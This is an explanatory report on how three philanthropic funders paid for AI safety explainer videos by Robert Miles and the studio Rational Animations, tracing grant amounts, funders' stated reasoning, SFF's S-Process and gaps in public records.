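# Grant funding of AI safety YouTube channels and animation studios

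## Who pays for videos about AI risk, and who makes them?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. An explainer video on the subject presents one idea from the field, such as a machine that pursues a badly specified goal too well, in terms that people with no training can understand. Most of these videos are on YouTube, where anyone can watch them for free. An explainer channel mainly publishes prepared explanations rather than interviews or news.

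Since 2019, three philanthropic funders have paid for much of this work: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). All three mostly fund research, policy work and training in AI, with video as a sideline.

The two most important video makers here are Robert Miles and Rational Animations. Miles, a British presenter, found an audience in the mid-2010s as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and started his own channel on AI safety in 2017. He talks to the camera, usually alone, and works through an argument or a research paper with simple drawings. Rational Animations is a studio that began publishing in 2021. It turns essays and stories about AI risk, rationality and the far future into cartoons, often with a cast of dogs. Miles narrates many of its videos.

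### Why advertising rarely covers the cost

YouTube pays a channel 55 percent of the advertising revenue from its ordinary videos once the channel has enough subscribers and viewing time to qualify. The channel's share is usually a few dollars per thousand views, depending on the country, the season and the subject. A video on a technical topic does well to get 200,000 views. At $5 per thousand, it earns $1,000 for what may be weeks of one person's work.

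The gap is much wider for animation. Good Ventures' grant page *Rational Animations* lists an award of about $1.5 million in February 2024 towards two years of the studio's animation costs. A channel would need about 300 million views to earn that much at the same rate.

Commercial sponsorship, where a company pays for a short promotion inside the video, usually brings in more per view than YouTube's advertisements. But sponsors want a large audience and a predictable schedule, and a presenter who publishes a few careful videos a year can offer little of either. Some channels, including Miles's, also collect monthly contributions from viewers.

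Coefficient Giving (2025) makes philanthropists' standard argument for stepping in, which is that markets underfund many types of advocacy because the benefits spread widely and nobody can easily charge for them. Explainer videos fit this description, so the market would underpay for a useful one, but the argument doesn't establish whether a particular video is useful.

### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

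The largest of the three funders is more an adviser than a fund, since most of the money belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By late 2025 the adviser had helped the couple give away over $4 billion.

Coefficient Giving says the company that employs most of its staff generally does not pay grants itself. A staff member investigates a proposed grant, and the company recommends it to a sister entity or an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation. The recipient of the recommendation then carries out legal checks and decides whether to fund the grant. The adviser and the payer can therefore each publish a record of the same grant, and the two records do not always match. Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations video animation costs* appears to describe the same two-year grant as the Good Ventures page, in nearly the same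 words, but lists exactly twice the number of euros.

Coefficient Giving's staff choose grants differently depending on what they can measure. For work on lead poisoning, they can track lead levels in the population. For work meant to reduce the chance of global catastrophe, they consider formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative, and rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. The money for Rational Animations came from the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme, so it falls in the second group. Grants to organisations commonly range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million.

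Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives several reasons. Many outsiders treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same organisation, although working with other donors had become a core activity. Open Philanthropy directed over $100 million from those donors in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 before the year ended. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had partly referred to an unusual degree of transparency, but staff found that the early practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert did not scale.

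When the name changed, the old programmes became funds that outside donors can join. Each fund now lists its own grants, which were previously listed in one central database, so anyone searching for video grants has to start by guessing which fund made them.

Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says the organisation will publish a page for almost every grant, except where publicity could endanger a grantee, help political opponents or breach a request for privacy. Staff sometimes put several similar grants on one page, and a backlog can delay publication. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its policy is much the same. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says it will publish "the vast majority" of grants, typically within a few months.

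### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF pooled donations made through EA Funds, a platform that grew out of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. A small group of fund managers read the applications and decided which to fund. Grants were typically tens of thousands of dollars, and many went to individuals, so the LTFF was the natural place for a solo presenter to apply first.

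Part of the LTFF's money came from the other two funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy. SFF's public grant list includes $675,000 for the LTFF in the first half of 2021 and $1,417,000 in the second, both from the same donor. Open Philanthropy later offered to match donations to the LTFF up to $3.5 million, and according to *EA Funds organisational update*, donors had used up the whole offer by 21 December 2023. Passing money on like this is called regranting. A video maker with an LTFF grant may therefore have been spending Open Philanthropy's or SFF's money, but the entry for the final grant would not show this. It would be a mistake to treat grants from all three funders to the same channel as independent endorsements.

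In its earlier years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published payout reports explaining its managers' reasons for each grant, which took a lot of time to write. EA Funds then set up a public database listing each grant's fund, recipient and amount, with a short summary of the project. Later grants are therefore easier to find, but it is harder to work out why they were made.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has closed and no longer takes applications or donations (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). Its managers decided to step back, and they explain in *Closing the LTFF* that they preferred to shut the fund because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

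### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications and donors then decide what to give. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. His money also funded the grant of about $2 million that started SFF in 2019. Many entries in SFF's 2026 list name a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, so the wealth behind Good Ventures now reaches applicants through SFF too. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million from the main 2026 round, compared with an estimate of $14–28 million.

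The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are larger than the LTFF's. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations, ranging from $15,950 to just over $2 million, with a median of about $240,000.

SFF allocates grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its evaluators, called Recommenders, change from round to round; there were twelve in 2025. For each application, an evaluator states how much the next dollar would be worth at every level of funding. Three numbers are usually enough: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which a further dollar is worth nothing, and an optional bend in the line between them. The donor fills in the same kind of curve for each evaluator to express how far to defer to that person. Software then hands out the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the evaluator whose next dollar the donor values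 most, and gives the money to the application where that evaluator values it most.

In a hypothetical example, a video channel applies for funding, and two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each have $100,000 to direct. Either can hold money back for a later round, and both value money held back at 0.5 per dollar.

- Ann values the channel's first dollar at 1 and thinks it could use nothing beyond $100,000. On a straight line between those points, the value falls to 0.5 at $50,000. She gives $50,000 and holds the rest.
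- Ben values the first dollar at 0.4 and sees no use for money beyond $50,000. Even his first dollar is worth less than holding it, so he gives nothing.

The channel gets $50,000, and Ben's doubts don't reduce that amount. Averaging the two curves would have given a very different result, because the average starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.5 at about $22,000. In 2025 SFF added an artificial evaluator that works from such an average, but it accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended. The rest still depended on which evaluators were keenest. In that round, one of three panels of evaluators accounted for the entire $200,000 recommended for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, while the other two panels and the average contributed nothing.

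A channel can also get a larger grant if funders think it could use more money. If Ann comes to believe that the channel could use up to $200,000, but values the first dollar no more than before, her line reaches 0.5 at $100,000 and the grant doubles.

The donor can adjust the amounts the formula produces, and a small board runs SFF. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process and says he is generally proud of it, complains in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF has been "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allows.

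Speculation grants and matching pledges also affect how to read SFF's figures. A speculation grant is an advance that one of about 40 trusted individuals can approve before a round ends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, SFF deducts this advance from whatever the round later recommends. A matching pledge is money that the donor pays only if the applicant raises funds elsewhere, at an agreed rate and up to a cap. Matching pledges made up more than a quarter of the 2025 total, so a published figure can include money that is never paid.

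SFF publishes its recommendations in a table listing the round, donor, applicant, amount, receiving charity and purpose, but it doesn't give its reasons. Recipients' names can also change. The 2025 announcement lists $100,000 for the Open Memetics Institute, while the current list has no such entry for that round but includes $100,000 for Epistemic Garden through the same charity. These are presumably the same recipient, so a search for either name would miss the other entry.

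### Five kinds of payment

Money can reach a video maker under several arrangements, and each leaves a different trace.

| Payment | What the payer is paying for | What the public can usually find |
|---|---|---|
| General support | The recipient's work as a whole | Recipient and amount, often with no mention of video |
| Grant for a stated purpose | A particular activity, such as animation | Recipient, amount and purpose |
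| Personal stipend | One person's time over a set period | Amount and field, sometimes without the name |
| Contractor agreement | A specified piece of work | Often nothing |
| Commercial sponsorship | A promotion inside the video | A disclosure to viewers, but no price |

Grants for general support are the hardest to interpret. Nearly every entry on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) list gives "general support" as its purpose, so a grant to an organisation that makes videos among other things cannot count as a grant for videos without further evidence. SFF also cannot fund individuals directly. Its 2026 rules require them to first find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf. A solo presenter might therefore appear only as a project of a charity unfamiliar to viewers.

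Stipends are hard to trace because in 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming individuals on most new grant pages and removed some names from old ones. If a presenter isn't named in its records today, that is weak evidence that it never paid them. A copy of a page saved before 2023 may include names missing from the live version.

Contracts leave the smallest public record. Open Philanthropy sometimes publishes contracts it considers "grant-like", such as a commission for research on a priority topic, but does not publish the rest. When a grantee hires a video maker out of its own budget, the funder's database lists only the grantee. The public can then connect the funder to the video only if the grantee or the video maker discloses the link.

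## What did Robert Miles receive, and what was it for?

The LTFF appears to have given Miles five grants totaling $357,537 between April 2019 and March 2024. Four, worth $302,575, mainly supported his own work. The fifth paid for extra fellows at AISafety.info, an online collection of answers to questions about AI safety that he was helping to build.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
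| April 2019 | $39,000 | Video content on AI alignment |
| September 2020 | $60,000 | Videos on AI safety, plus communication and media support for AI safety organisations |
| January 2022 | $82,000 | None in the payout reports |
| March 2023 | $54,962 | Additional fellows for AISafety.info |
| Between May 2023 and March 2024 | $121,575 | One-year stipend, contractors and other expenses for communications and outreach |

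The January 2022 grant is the hardest to confirm. Longterm Wiki, a website that copies the fund's grant list, lists a 2022 grant to Miles, but the fund's payout reports seem to omit it. The payout report *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) covers the second half of 2021 and has no entry for him. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from January 2022 and lists the money for AISafety.info, but no award of $82,000 to Miles or to an anonymous grantee. Grantees can ask the fund to leave them out of its reports, but Miles's other grants are all public, so an oversight seems more likely.

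### Why the fund backed him in 2019

Miles had been running his own channel for about two years when the Long-Term Future Fund first paid him. The grant was $39,000, close to the average for that round. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained his reasons for it at some length in the fund's *April 2019* (2019).

In his application, Miles said he wanted to show intelligent, technically minded young people that AI safety was a real research field with hard unsolved problems and job openings. He also wanted to give people already in the field something they could share, so that they didn't have to explain the ideas themselves or send technical documents that nobody would read. Finally, he wanted to push himself to study the papers and textbooks and eventually become a technical researcher.

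Habryka argued that video was a good medium for explaining difficult ideas, and that Miles was the only person he knew working on the long-term future who had put serious effort into getting better at it. Miles was also already helping organisations make videos about their own ideas.

Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while his appearances on Computerphile often passed 100,000, even on topics like logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved) and corrigibility (whether an AI system would let people correct it or shut it down), a term Miles coined. Habryka took this as a good sign. But Computerphile had its own subscribers, and the grant was mainly for videos on Miles's own channel. Habryka didn't say how much of the difference he attributed to Miles and how much to Computerphile.

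Habryka seems to have cared more about how Miles explained things. Miles presented AI safety as a problem in computer science rather than a moral or political position, and he didn't divide machine learning researchers into good and bad camps. He talked to researchers at organizations such as DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about which concepts needed better explanations. Habryka found the results simple and accurate, and he liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers rather than get as many views as possible. By that standard, a video with 20,000 views could be a success if the right few hundred people watched it, though neither Habryka nor Miles proposed a way to check whether they had.

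Habryka's one stated reservation was about Miles possibly working with RAISE, a group developing an online course in AI safety. Miles had asked for money in the previous round to make videos with them. Habryka had doubts about the course and about whether working on it was the best use of Miles's talent. He preferred that Miles make his own videos and help other organisations, but left him free to keep working with RAISE if Miles thought that was more valuable.

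### The 2020 renewal

The second grant, of $60,000, funded media support for AI safety organisations as well as videos. It was the third largest of the twelve grants in its round and about 15 percent of the total. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), Habryka called it mostly a renewal and reprinted his 2019 reasoning, so the two write-ups shouldn't count as separate assessments of Miles's method.

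Average views on Miles's own channel appeared to have quintupled, usually passing 100,000 per video, about the level of his Computerphile appearances a year earlier. This is the best evidence in the grant write-ups that the first grant went well, but Habryka didn't say how he had calculated the average. Old videos keep collecting views, so some of the rise could have happened without any new work, and a growing channel might have kept growing without the grant.

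Habryka also said it would not surprise him if more than 15 percent of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had found it through Miles's channel. He cited no survey and admitted that he was very unsure how much engagement the views represented. If he was close to right, $60,000 was very little to pay for one of the main ways people discovered the field.

Habryka also explained how the grant could do harm. If the field grew quickly, it might become harder to coordinate, bad ideas might spread, and too many people might join without the background or talent to contribute much. He thought there was at least a 5 percent chance that growth would be bad for the field at that point, in which case a more popular channel would do more damage. He trusted Miles to be careful about how he introduced people to the field and to change course if outreach turned out to be harmful. The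 write-up doesn't describe any other safeguard.

### How far the money stretched

Each grant was larger than the last, apart from the one for fellows, but the gaps between them were long. If the 2019 grant had to last until September 2020, it was worth about $27,500 a year. On the same basis, the 2020 grant was worth $45,000 a year and the 2022 grant at most $61,500. The LTFF was therefore paying much less than a professional salary for most of this period, though Miles had other income, including contributions from viewers.

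The last grant to Miles included a personal stipend of $71,000 for the year, less than the fund usually aimed to pay. Bergal and colleagues explain that managers often started from about 70 percent of what they thought a person could earn in industry, especially for new grantees. Under that rule, Miles's stipend would imply industry pay of only about $101,000. In September 2022 the same fund had awarded John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, $180,000 for a year's research.

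At the earlier rate of $5 per thousand views, Miles would have needed 71 videos a year with 200,000 views each to earn that $71,000 from advertising.

Some of this money probably came from Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45 percent of the fund's budget in 2022. If the same share applied to the $82,000 grant in January 2022, about $37,000 of it came from Open Philanthropy.

### A stipend for more than videos

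By the time of the last grant, of $121,575, the LTFF was paying for a small outreach operation. The grant covered a $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). Ashgro, Miles's fiscal sponsor, administered the money. In return, Miles was to make YouTube videos, appear on podcasts, help researchers communicate their work, build an online community for newcomers and continue working on AISafety.info.

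The fund approved about 19 percent of applications in those eleven months, down from 37 percent in the previous sixteen. Miles's grant was about three times the average size.

Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the explanation, based the case on Miles's record and his relatively low stipend rather than on the earlier argument that nobody else could do the job. He said the fund had been Miles's first significant funder, had been consistently happy with his progress, and considered the past impact of his outreach "surprisingly large". A typical video got between 100,000 and 200,000 views, well below the top technical channels but more than almost any other technical outreach on AI safety. Zhang had the impression that many researchers liked how Miles presented their ideas. He also thought the stipend was substantially less than Miles could have earned elsewhere, and less than other people with both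 technical knowledge and communication skills were paid.

The LTFF's assessment warrants some caution because the fund had supported the project for years. Zhang chose which grants to highlight partly to help donors decide whether to give to the fund, and he warned that they were probably not typical. But he also described two problems with this grant.

The first was all of Miles's work other than the videos. Zhang thought it unlikely that this work was as valuable as the YouTube channel, though he admitted it was hard to judge because much of it was things like private advice to researchers. The manager who led the investigation was more positive and considered the other work significantly better than the weakest projects the fund was still supporting. The fund made the grant despite this disagreement. Its general policy was to lean towards funding when one manager was very keen and the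 others were neutral.

The second was that Miles had been making very few videos, his most valued work, when the fund renewed its support. Zhang reported no new ones in the past year until a very long one that he considered high quality. It summarised many of the year's events in AI and AI safety, and Miles used part of it to explain why he had produced so little. Zhang didn't give the month of the award, so it is unclear how much of the gap fell within the year the grant paid for.

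The stipend was not necessarily wasted during that gap, since it covered other duties and a long script may take months. But Zhang thought the videos were worth more than the rest of the work. If he was right, the fund was paying for the less valuable part of the job for much of that time. A contract for a set number of videos would have avoided this, but it would also have taken away the freedom that Habryka deliberately left Miles in 2019.

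None of the payout reports gives the number of videos Miles released under a particular grant. The managers cited average views and their own opinion of the videos' quality, and neither measure would fall if he published less often. A count of releases might have revealed the problem sooner.

Some help also reached Miles through grants listed under other names. In the same period the fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for people in AI safety. Habryka supported that grant partly because one of the nonprofit's leaders had helped moderate Miles's server on Discord, a chat platform. He thought the server made the videos more useful. Two other managers who looked closely at the application doubted that it met the fund's standard, but it passed on a vote.

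### Was it $300,000 or $1 million?

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) listed Miles's cost as $1 million in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, which tried to compare how much viewing each AI safety channel got for its money. The study was modeled on GiveWell, which does similar work on global health charities. Miles had missed Abramovitch and Chen's messages asking for his figures, and he responded in the comments under the study.

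Miles didn't think his funding could add up to $1 million. He had paid for his early work himself and, as far as he could remember, first asked for money in 2018, when he got about $40,000 for a year. That must be the $39,000 grant from April 2019. The earlier date may come from his previous application, which involved RAISE. He said he hadn't kept good track of his grants, so he asked Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Its estimate was about $300,000, less than he had expected.

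The lower figure, $300,000, fits the grants in the table. The four that mainly supported Miles's own work total $302,575, or about $221,000 without the poorly documented $82,000 from 2022. The $300,000 figure seems to leave out the grant for AISafety.info fellows, which is reasonable when estimating what Miles had to spend on his own work. As another commenter pointed out, it is too high for the videos alone because he also used LTFF money for other projects.

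Abramovitch and Chen had started from about the same number. They found a record of about $300,000 from the LTFF over three years, or about $100,000 a year, and multiplied that by ten because Miles had been making videos for roughly ten years. According to a reply to Miles, the total was meant to include the value of his unpaid work, though this was "a tricky calculation".

Unpaid time is worth counting because a presenter who works for nothing is giving up a salary and will probably want one eventually. If evaluators count only money spent, a channel can look very cost-effective while its owner can afford to work unpaid. Abramovitch made this argument in the comments and said he had treated every channel the same way.

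The study's figure of $100,000 a year is much too high as an estimate of what Miles received. Its three years are presumably the ones in which he received grants, but the money had to last longer than that. From April 2019 to the end of the last one-year stipend, the four grants averaged less than $60,000 a year. The figure is more plausible as an estimate of what his time was worth, since the LTFF thought $71,000 was substantially below what he could earn.

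Ten years looks too long, though, because Miles started his own channel only in 2017. Eight years at $100,000 would give $800,000, or less if he wasn't working on videos full-time throughout. The study also left his Computerphile videos out of his viewing figures, so its estimate includes the cost of his early years as a guest there but omits most of the audience.

About $300,000 is the better starting point for a donor asking what the LTFF's money bought. Hiring a new presenter to do the same job would probably cost more, because Miles covered the first years himself and later worked for less than he could have earned. Neither figure is his total income, which would also include viewers' contributions and advertising.

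## What did Rational Animations receive, and what did it produce with the money?

Public records show about $3.2 million in grants to Rational Animations, about 87 percent of it from Open Philanthropy. In September 2025 the studio reported a higher total, $4,395,132, and it isn't clear where the rest came from.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $30,000 |
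| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000, in two grants |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | €1,379,162 (about $1.5 million), originally €2,740,000 (about $3 million) |

Two rows of the table are uncertain. The published size of the 2024 grant has changed twice. FTX went bankrupt within months of awarding its grant, so the studio may have had to return the money.

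### A couple and an old Minecraft channel

The studio's founder, who posts online as "Writer", started making animated videos with a girlfriend in February 2021. She did the animation and graphics, while Writer chose the topics, wrote and narrated the scripts, and promoted the channel. Writer (2021) said in *Introducing Rational Animations* that the long-term aim was to make high-quality animations about rationality and effective altruism. The announcement did not mention AI.

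Writer had already used the channel as a teenager for videos such as one about building a simple artificial neuron in Minecraft, and most of the early audience came from those videos. The first animated videos covered Bitcoin, the halo effect (assuming that attractive people have other good qualities) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take).

In April 2021 the couple received $30,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF that supports projects to build the effective altruism movement. The average grant in that round was about $47,000. Writer planned to spend the money on the animator's equipment, six months' salary, a new narrator and possibly some paid promotion, though earlier YouTube advertisements had been disappointing.

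Buck Shlegeris, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021). His case started with Robert Miles's channel, which he thought did a lot of good by introducing people to AI safety, giving a sixth hour of material to people who had already heard five, and helping people in the field keep up with research. Shlegeris thought Rational Animations' videos were "nowhere near as well-made" as Miles's, and that the channel would probably never produce much strong content.

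Shlegeris funded it anyway because he thought it had a good enough chance of improving. The couple were dedicated, understood the ideas and had a contact who might be able to advise them on succeeding on YouTube. They also wanted feedback, which made him less worried about poor or harmful videos. For example, when a reader complained under Writer's announcement that the titles didn't sound like they were about rationality, Writer changed two of them. Shlegeris also thought that even if the channel failed, its creators would have learned video production, which might be useful to other projects.

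Shlegeris said he would judge any renewal mainly on the quality of the work, not on views or subscribers. He doesn't seem to have had to make that judgement, because Open Philanthropy started paying for the animation seven months later. The fund then adopted a default rule against supporting organisations that had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to seek more. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) explained that a grantee with money from both could receive more than Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen to give. It allowed exceptions, such as an urgent need for a small amount.

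The most detailed public reasoning for funding Rational Animations is about its smallest grant, and the person who wrote that reasoning expected the channel to disappoint. Open Philanthropy's grant pages state the purpose of the grants but include no assessment of the videos.

### From one animator to nine

Open Philanthropy recommended $285,000 for Rational Animations in November 2021. It had asked for applications from outreach projects that would grow the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks.

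This fit poorly with Writer's own plans. Writer had promised not to urge viewers to join LessWrong or the EA Forum, the main discussion sites for rationality and effective altruism, and to stop linking to them directly if the channel became big, for fear that a flood of newcomers would lower the quality of discussion. The promise may well have been wise, but it removed the easiest way to check whether the channel was growing the community. Interested viewers would have to find the sites on their own, perhaps months later.

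The studio grew quickly after that. Writer (2022) announced in *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* that the studio had just hired nine animators and could also afford to use outside animation studios. Until then, one person had animated everything on the channel. The 2021 grants alone probably didn't cover this, since $285,000 split nine ways is less than $32,000 each, with nothing left for scripts, sound or narration. Writer had probably either received the FTX money by then or was expecting it.

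By then Miles was the narrator. Any narration fee would come on top of his LTFF grants, and no funder would list it under his name.

In an undated comment, probably from late 2022 or early 2023 because it links to a script contest, Writer expressed interest in hiring a scriptwriter, a fact-checker, a community manager, a social media manager and an illustrator, all as contractors. Writer also warned that funding was only certain until about March. If that meant March 2023, the studio was close to running out of money when Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,000,000 that May.

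### Did the studio spend too little on scripts?

The September 2022 contest offered $5,000 for a script of up to 2,500 words, or about 17 minutes of narration. Writer expected to award up to four prizes, perhaps more, and to turn the winning scripts into videos. Winners might also get a job offer. Anyone who suggested an existing piece of writing could earn $500 if the studio used it unchanged.

The studio asked entrants to give a source for every claim. Writers should assume that viewers were very smart but knew nothing about the subject, and should concentrate on the few points needed for a solid understanding. They should explain ideas without simplifying them, use stories and concrete details, and avoid a dull opening, since that was especially bad for engagement on YouTube. The studio also welcomed fiction, although everything on the channel so far had been an explainer.

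William Kiely, a viewer who had watched all the channel's videos about the long-term future, thought the prize was too small. He argued that the script mattered more than the animation. For example, he thought Rational Animations' video promoting the book *What We Owe the Future* was significantly better than Kurzgesagt's, even though Kurzgesagt was a much larger animation channel and presumably had more animators and money. He also pointed out that entrants might write the best script and still get nothing, because Writer had promised between zero and four prizes.

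Writer agreed that the expected reward might be low but kept the prizes as they were. The studio was spending much less on scripts than on animation, and Writer expected this to continue as the team grew, because animation "is just way costlier". Writer also expected the share of spending on scripts to rise a little, with more scriptwriters and at least one fact-checker.

The contest produced few usable scripts. Writer dropped the October deadline and at one point had read every entry without choosing a winner. Later, Writer reported one winner and one person who had claimed a bonus prize. This fits Kiely's warning, but Writer's high standards may have been the cause, and a larger prize might only have attracted more weak entries.

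Kiely's comparison is one viewer's opinion of two videos, so it isn't enough to decide how a studio should divide its budget. The question still matters to funders, because the stated purpose of all Open Philanthropy's grants to the studio was to support animation costs. If Kiely was right about scripts, the grants paid mainly for the less important part of the work. In the studio's defence, good scripts were evidently hard to buy, and viewers may skip a well-written video if the animation looks poor.

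The studio also commissioned scripts. According to *RA bounty looking for feedback on screenplay about AI risk*, Jamie Wahls and Arthur Frost were writing an episodic science fiction comedy for the studio about AI going wrong in more or less catastrophic ways. Readers could earn $500 for criticism that led the pair to rewrite at least two episodes from scratch, and $100 for smaller improvements that made the story more credible or entertaining. Paying for criticism before animation starts makes sense because replacing a page of dialogue costs far less than replacing a finished scene.

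### The FTX money

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* lists a $400,000 award to Rational Animations from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and lasted less than a year. Writer applied in early 2022, and the fund promised to be in touch by 20 April. It missed that date and replied after Writer sent a reminder, waited eight days without an answer, and complained in public. The award therefore probably came between late April and November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy.

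That timing put the grant at risk, because US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company try to recover some payments, including donations, from the two years before it failed. *FTX examiner report* describes how FTX's managers in bankruptcy collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Their lawyers thought the smallest donations were probably not worth the cost of recovering, but many people with grants below $50,000 had still received letters asking for money back. Rational Animations had received at least eight times that amount.

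Neither the studio nor the FTX estate seems to have said publicly whether the studio returned the money. In the comments under *Rational Animations Script Writing Contest*, one reader asked whether the contest had survived the collapse of FTX. Writer told another entrant, apparently around the same time, that it was still open. This suggests the studio wasn't in immediate financial trouble, but it could have kept running while it negotiated or repaid the money.

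The deadline for bringing these claims has passed, at least for grantees in the United States. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* suggests that people elsewhere with large grants might still want to talk to a lawyer, although the risk is probably more hypothetical than real. A commenter doubted that the grantee's country made any difference. Rational Animations may be one of the grantees outside the United States, since its 2024 grant was in euros. An expired deadline doesn't show that the studio kept the money, because the studio could have repaid it earlier.

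### Three versions of the 2024 grant

Open Philanthropy originally described the February 2024 grant as €2,740,000 over two years, or about $2,980,355. Good Ventures later listed half that amount, €1,370,000, and noted that the figure had changed in January 2025. Another revision in October 2025 raised it to €1,379,162. At the exchange rate Good Ventures used, that is about $1,505,000, or about $10,000 more than before.

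Neither organisation seems to have explained the halving. A later version of Open Philanthropy's page used a new name for the grant programme but still listed the old amount.

Good Ventures' revised figure isn't exactly half of the original in dollars. It is lower by $1,485,000, a suspiciously round number. The original total may have had two parts of €1,370,000 each, one converted at an actual exchange rate and the other at an estimated rate, with the revision removing the estimated part. That wouldn't show why the second part was removed, or whether the studio got the same money some other way.

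The January 2025 version of the grant comes to about $62,000 a month, half of the original 2024 grant's $124,000 or so. The $1 million from May 2023 was worth about $111,000 a month if it had to last until the next grant in February 2024. Unless the studio had saved a good deal from earlier grants, it would have had to sharply cut back its work with employed animators or find other money.

### Where did the other $1.2 million come from?

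Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen found the gap while estimating the studio's costs for their comparison of AI safety channels. They found $400,000 from FTX and $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, a figure that evidently uses the halved 2024 grant. They added about 10 percent for donors they might have missed, which gives roughly $3.5 million. Rational Animations then told them it had spent more and received more grants than they thought, for a total of $4,395,132.

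With the latest figure for the 2024 grant, Open Philanthropy's awards total about $2.79 million. FTX's $400,000 raises the total to about $3.19 million, which leaves about $1.2 million unexplained. The EA Infrastructure Fund's $30,000 accounts for only a small part of that.

The size of the gap depends on the two uncertain grants. The table below compares the studio's total with the known grants, including the $30,000.

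| Size of the 2024 grant | If the studio kept the FTX money | If it returned all of it |
|---|---|---|
| €1,379,162 (latest) | $1.18 million unexplained | $1.58 million unexplained |
| €2,740,000 (original) | Known grants exceed the total by $0.30 million | $0.10 million unexplained |

Of the four combinations, the one that counts the 2024 grant at its original size and leaves out FTX comes closest to the studio's total. This is weak evidence, because one of the four could easily come close by chance. Good Ventures had also halved the grant eight months before the studio gave its total, and the grant's two-year term still had about five months left.

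It is also unclear whether the $4,395,132 is spending or grants, because Abramovitch and Chen describe it as both. Such an exact number probably came from the studio's accounts. If it is spending, advertising revenue, viewer contributions and client payments could all have covered part of it. Writer had set up a page for regular contributions on Patreon by spring 2021. If it is grants, the table is missing at least one substantial funder or several smaller ones.

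More than a quarter of the studio's total funding is missing from public grant lists, so anyone relying on them would underestimate the cost of its videos by that much. Abramovitch and Chen allowed for some hidden funding, but their estimate was still almost $900,000 too low.

### What the studio made

Rational Animations received $4,395,132 between February 2021 and September 2025, an average of about $80,000 a month. The couple started on about $5,000 a month, if the first grant lasted the six months they planned for.

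Animation is expensive partly because it takes so many steps. After the script is written, a team sketches each shot in a storyboard and designs the characters and settings. Animators then make the drawings move, and editors combine the layers into finished frames and fit them to the sound. Someone also has to keep the work on schedule. A presenter like Miles mainly needs a script, a camera and some editing.

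The money seems to have paid for better-looking videos. In the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's study, Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, named Rational Animations as the most polished channel in the comparison, tied with AI in Context, which is run by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. He also noted that Rational Animations had the most views. Trazzi was complaining about the low scores of several channels, including his own, but he had no obvious reason to flatter Rational Animations.

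Abramovitch replied that the studio had spent more than all the other channels combined. This is consistent with the study's figures, in which spending by Miles, AI Species, AI in Context, Cognitive Revolution and the Future of Life Institute's podcast totals about $2.6 million, including $1 million for Miles that is probably an overestimate. The studio ranked only eighth in the study for viewing per dollar, mainly because of its high spending.

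Not all of that spending went on AI. In September 2022 Writer listed the channel's six videos about the long-term future. Two explain the economist Robin Hanson's theory of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand through space. Three are about how good the future could be and why people should care about it. Probably only one, *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)*, was mainly about AI. It adapts *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the studio's largest funder. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for the video.

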